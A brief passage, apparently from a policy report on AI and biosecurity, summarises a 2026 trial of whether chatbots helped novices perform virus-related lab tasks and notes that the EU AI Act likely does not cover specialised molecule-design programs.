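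The best 2026 evidence on practical skill concerns general chatbots. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks similar to the steps for producing a virus. About 5% of those with chatbots completed the main series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did slightly better on most individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. The results support the view that practical skill is still an obstacle for beginners. They provide little evidence about newer models, or about experts who already have the skill and use specialised design programs.

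Most of the EU's AI Act would probably not apply to such a program. It is not a general-purpose model, so the duties for those models do not cover it, and designing molecules is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.
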